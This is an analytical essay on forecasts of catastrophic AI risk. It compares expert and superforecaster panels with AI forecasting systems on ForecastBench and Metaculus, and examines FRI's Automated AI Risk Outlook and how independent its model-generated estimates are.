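The forecasts that don't assume a scenario allow a rough check on the disputed scenario question. A person's overall forecast should be the average of her forecasts for each scenario, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If the moderate scenario were no more dangerous than the slow one, the overall forecast of 2% by 2050 would require a weight of 25% on rapid progress, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. The figures for 2030 give 24%. If the moderate scenario is more dangerous, as the panel's reasoning suggests, the weight must be lower. The experts' answers therefore imply at most about a one-in-four chance of rapid progress by 2030, although a group's medians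 needn't fit together as exactly as one person's forecasts should.

### Why the new figures can't be compared directly with those of 2022

Neither the new 10% for 2100 nor the new 2% is directly comparable with the 12% that the median AI expert gave in 2022, because the 2022 forecasts covered every possible pace of progress and each new one covers only one. Comparing them therefore can't establish whether experts' concern has barely changed or fallen sharply. An expert who gives 2% in one scenario and 10% in the other could have an overall estimate anywhere between them.

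The unconditional forecasts can be compared more fairly, since both surveys set the threshold at a tenth of humanity within five years. The AI experts of 2022 gave 5% for 2050 and 0.35% for 2030, while LEAP's experts gave 2% and 0.3%. But these are different people. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, many of whom don't specialise in AI risk, and fewer of them have ties to effective altruism. The drop from 5% to 2% may reflect who answered more than any change of opinion, and it fits the suspicion that a wider range of experts would have given lower estimates in 2022.

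Superforecasters have moved closer to experts on AI's general impact. FRI's account of the survey doesn't show whether they have also done so on the risk of catastrophe, because it gives median forecasts on that question only for experts.

The conditional forecasts also don't measure the effect of speeding up AI. A world with rapid progress probably differs in other ways, such as larger investments or weaker regulation, and forecasters will have taken these into account.

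### Government action and biological risk

Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count under the written criteria because Anthropic had already released the models. Most people would probably still say that it contradicted the forecasts of panellists who had expected governments to leave new models alone.

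FRI had used conditional forecasts for a narrower danger in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025). It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, those rates imply chances of about 3% and 14%.

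Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030. Tests by FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then suggested that OpenAI's o3 model already had. An expert who stood by her conditional forecast should therefore have moved to the higher figure at once. The study shows that conditional forecasts can be used to record how worried people would be about a development before it arrives. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models, together with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4% a year.

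### Benefits and economic effects

The next survey, in June and July 2026, asked about AI's benefits under the same scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 85 by 2100 if progress is slow and to 95 if it is rapid. The median expert also expected annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall from about 2.5 million to 1.65 million by 2050 in the slow scenario and to 500,000 in the rapid one. Superforecasters also expected fewer of these deaths if progress is rapid, but they predicted a smaller difference between the scenarios than experts did.

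The panel's economic forecasts were modest for a world in which AI matches the best human minds. If AI progressed rapidly by 2030, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year recently, and gave a 10% chance of growth of 10% or more. Many panellists expected poverty and weak health systems to limit what new technology could do. The median forecast for life satisfaction barely changed under any scenario.

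People can accept the same description of AI's abilities and still expect very different consequences. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) split up the variation in experts' economic forecasts. Most of it came from disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from disagreement about how soon such AI would arrive. A similar pattern had appeared in estimates of catastrophe in FRI's 2023 debate.

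## AI systems as forecasters of AI risk

AI systems can answer far more questions than FRI's panel and answer them again every week. Since September 2026, FRI has also published AI systems' estimates of catastrophic risk. The main argument for taking these estimates seriously is how well AI systems now forecast ordinary events.

### How an AI forecasting system works

An AI forecasting system is usually a program that runs one or more language models through a series of steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the company Cassi AI. The system splits a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, collects articles and discards old or irrelevant ones. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

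In early 2026, for example, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. A system might run one search for reports that the company had hired banks and another for how long similar companies had taken to file. If five forecasts were 3%, 4%, 4%, 6% and 15% (invented figures), the median would be 4%, and the 15% outlier would have little effect on it.

Many systems then make a statistical adjustment. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses a supervising model to reconcile several forecasts, then corrects the result for calibration. If events that a system puts at 80% have happened 90% of the time, the correction moves its later 80% forecasts towards 90%. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, winning systems also cap extreme probabilities. This limits the damage from a confident error, but a system that never went below 1% could not give accurate probabilities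 for catastrophes much less likely than that.

Bots that do more elaborate research have begun to outperform simple ones. Metaculus enters its own simple bots in its contests. These bots search the internet and then forecast five times from a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt includes advice to give extra weight to the outcome if nothing changes, much as superforecasters start from the outside view. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the best of these bots came second out of 96 in mid-2025 but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026.

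The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says the two are now close, mainly because AI can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, a system from Preseen, a company de Neufville works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Such systems still sometimes misapply probability and fail on some web pages.

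### The July 2026 result on ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from regularly published figures, such as share prices and economic statistics. The market questions come from Metaculus, Polymarket and two other forecasting platforms. FRI considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up figures and calculating base rates.

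In July 2026 FRI announced that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. AI had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system was now the first AI system to rank above them on market questions. Good Judgment notes that in a survey FRI published in February, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028.

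FRI calculated how often chance would put the superforecasters at least as far ahead as they were if they and the AI system were equally accurate. The result was 41% for Cassi's system and 14 to 16% for the others. A very low figure would be good evidence that the superforecasters were better, but a high one means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. The data may not rule out a large difference either.

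The results on market questions are highly uncertain. ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the platform's own price from each forecaster's score, so a negative result means the forecaster beat the market. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, Dominus (2026) calculated −0.0173 for the superforecasters and −0.0220 for Cassi's system. Cassi's lead is therefore 0.0047, but the margins of error imply a 95% range from about 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters'. Both ends of that range are larger than the superforecasters' measured advantage over the market. Much of the uncertainty arises because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved.

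The published index can also mislead. In April the superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By August they trailed Cassi's system by 75.6 to 76.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Their score fell because FRI rescales the index by the average difficulty of all market questions, and that average had risen.

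### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that FRI was comparing improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts often. This limitation matters because taking the median of 39 people's forecasts reduces random errors but doesn't replace the evidence they would have shared in a team. In the 2011–2015 tournament, teams' advantage was greatest late in the period a question was open, which a single forecast doesn't capture. The format didn't favour the AI systems, which also made only one forecast per market question, but it left out part of what superforecasters do well.

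The age of the human forecasts matters less on market questions, because FRI scores each side against market prices from its own period. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because traders now use AI, today's AI systems are measured against a harder benchmark. FRI acknowledges that its difficulty adjustment is becoming less reliable and that results may shift as more questions resolve. It also says the overlapping margins of error are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. FRI planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

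One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought the comparison was unfair to AI because it set a single model against a crowd's median forecast. That objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

Good Judgment also disputes that market questions test judgement about new situations. FRI's examples include whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. A forecaster can approach both with sports or climate statistics, much like a dataset question. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point is sound.

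### Copying the market price

ForecastBench shows human and AI forecasters each market question's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. This suggests the model copied the prices, though a good independent forecaster would also tend to agree with an accurate market.

Dominus worked out what copying alone would have scored on the 0–100 index in August 2026.

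| Forecast | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price shown, unchanged | 70.9 |
| The price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Ordinary models got nearly all their accuracy from the market price. They did barely better than forecasting 50% every time when they weren't given the price, and when they were, they would have done better by submitting it unchanged. These models lacked the leading systems' research tools, so the 51.5 doesn't show how Cassi's system would do without prices.

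Copying the market price can't produce Cassi's score, because even the newer price would have scored 4.3 points lower. The superforecasters also used the price, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. But it is uncertain whether Cassi's lead over the market would last. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they saw, but the scores compare them with the newer, more accurate price. Dominus also argues that Cassi's result doesn't need the correction because FRI had already singled Cassi out. This is unconvincing, because FRI did so based on Cassi's performance on the same leaderboard.

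*AIA Forecaster* provides better evidence that AI can add information that market prices lack. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the system was slightly less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone, so the system must have done more than copy prices.

A Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions was less encouraging. According to Good Judgment, the AI system only matched the market, and it wrote in its explanations that it relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The cut happened, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.006, so this one decision is weak evidence about whether superforecasters or the market forecast better.

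### Live contests on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids several of these problems by giving people and bots the same new questions. It chose ten professional forecasters for their records on the site. They have three days for each question and can discuss it. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes and can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, then compares the two teams' combined forecasts.

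On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the human professionals gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means the bots gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The table combines figures from the spring report and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

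| Season | Bots' average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The summer range is an estimate from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. The summer contest produced the smallest gap, but its range is wider than the spring one, so it is not the strongest evidence of equality. The change between the two seasons could easily be due to chance, but the improvement since mid-2025 is far too large to be noise.

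The professionals' advantage is clearer when they compete individually. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Cassi's entry finished behind all ten in spring, a few months before FRI announced that Cassi had probably reached parity with superforecasters. But the professionals could see one another's forecasts, so even their individual scores partly reflect teamwork. Adding more bots to a team doesn't necessarily improve its score. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten bots.

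AI systems also do well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. Preseen's system came third in spring 2026, and on 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. De Neufville compares these results to exhibition matches, because the cup is not a strict head-to-head test. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* adds that a season has only about fifty questions, so luck can have a large effect on the rankings.

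ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests have different weaknesses, but both indicate that the best AI systems are now roughly as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses AI models to forecast catastrophes. It uses the four models that score highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family. At the launch in September 2026, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

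The table shows the estimates of 10 September beside human medians for an AI catastrophe.

| By the end of | AIRO | FRI's expert panel, 2026 | AI experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 5% | 0.73% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 12% | 2.13% |

The models forecast a 0.01% risk within 12 months. Their forecasts for later dates imply a risk of about 0.3% a year between 2031 and 2050 and a little over 0.1% a year after that. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 1.1% by 2030, 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100.

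The models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 varied widely around the median. Opus 5 gave 1.5%, GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, and the other two models averaged 6%. AIRO also includes questions about humans losing control to AI, which may not show up in a count of deaths, and about smaller disasters such as cyberattacks and epidemics. These can qualify through economic damage alone, with $220 billion counting the same as 100,000 deaths, so the forecasts are not estimates of deaths.

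### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

AIRO's models also forecast how risk would change with the speed of AI progress. Each model predicts the best score on Epoch AI's index six months ahead, then estimates the risk if the score is higher or lower than expected. In September, their median prediction for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the models' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. At that rate, an estimate of 0.47% would rise to about 0.67%.

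AI's record on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier FRI had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions. The experts Alexander interviewed thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. FRI is preparing a new test.

As with the expert panel's scenarios, conditional forecasts don't show what a decision would cause, which is usually what policymakers want to know. FRI is using the strategy game Freeciv to study how well AI answers causal questions. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows. This can show whether an AI system distinguishes causes from correlations, though in a world much simpler than the real one.

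### Short-range skill and long-range risk

AI systems forecast about as well as superforecasters on short-range questions, but that doesn't settle which long-range estimates to trust. AIRO's 12.3% estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters' 2.13% from 2022, though four years of AI progress may explain some of the gap. Among participants in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the first resolved questions also had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. Very small probabilities are equally hard to check whether a person or a machine produces them.

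Good forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published a solution in September. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but this one fits a long run of underestimates. If AIRO's models also underestimate progress, their conditional forecasts imply that their risk estimates are too low.

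FRI can get some evidence of AIRO's accuracy because some of the forecasts are for only six months ahead, and the questions about cyberattacks and other incidents have lower thresholds than a global catastrophe. If enough of those incidents occur, FRI could check how well the models predicted them. FRI would still have to assume that models that predict these incidents well can also predict disasters thousands of times larger.

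### Whether AI forecasts are independent evidence

AIRO's estimates are close to those of the 2022 AI experts at all three dates. The two sets of estimates may not be independent, which would weaken the support each gives the other. The results of the 2022 tournament are public, and the models may have seen them in training or found them while searching. A model could then start from a published estimate and adjust it slightly, as with the market price on ForecastBench. The match may also be a coincidence, since the superforecasters' much lower figures were published in the same place.

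The four models are also far from independent. They come from two companies, learned from much of the same human writing and search the same web. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), the average of all four would be only as informative as about 1.2 independent forecasts, so agreement among them would add little confidence. The companies may also have trained their models in ways that affect their answers to questions about AI risk.

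Researchers could test part of this by removing published risk estimates from the models' search results and asking the same questions again. A large change in the forecasts would show that the models had been relying on those estimates. If the forecasts changed little, the models could still be relying on estimates from their training data.
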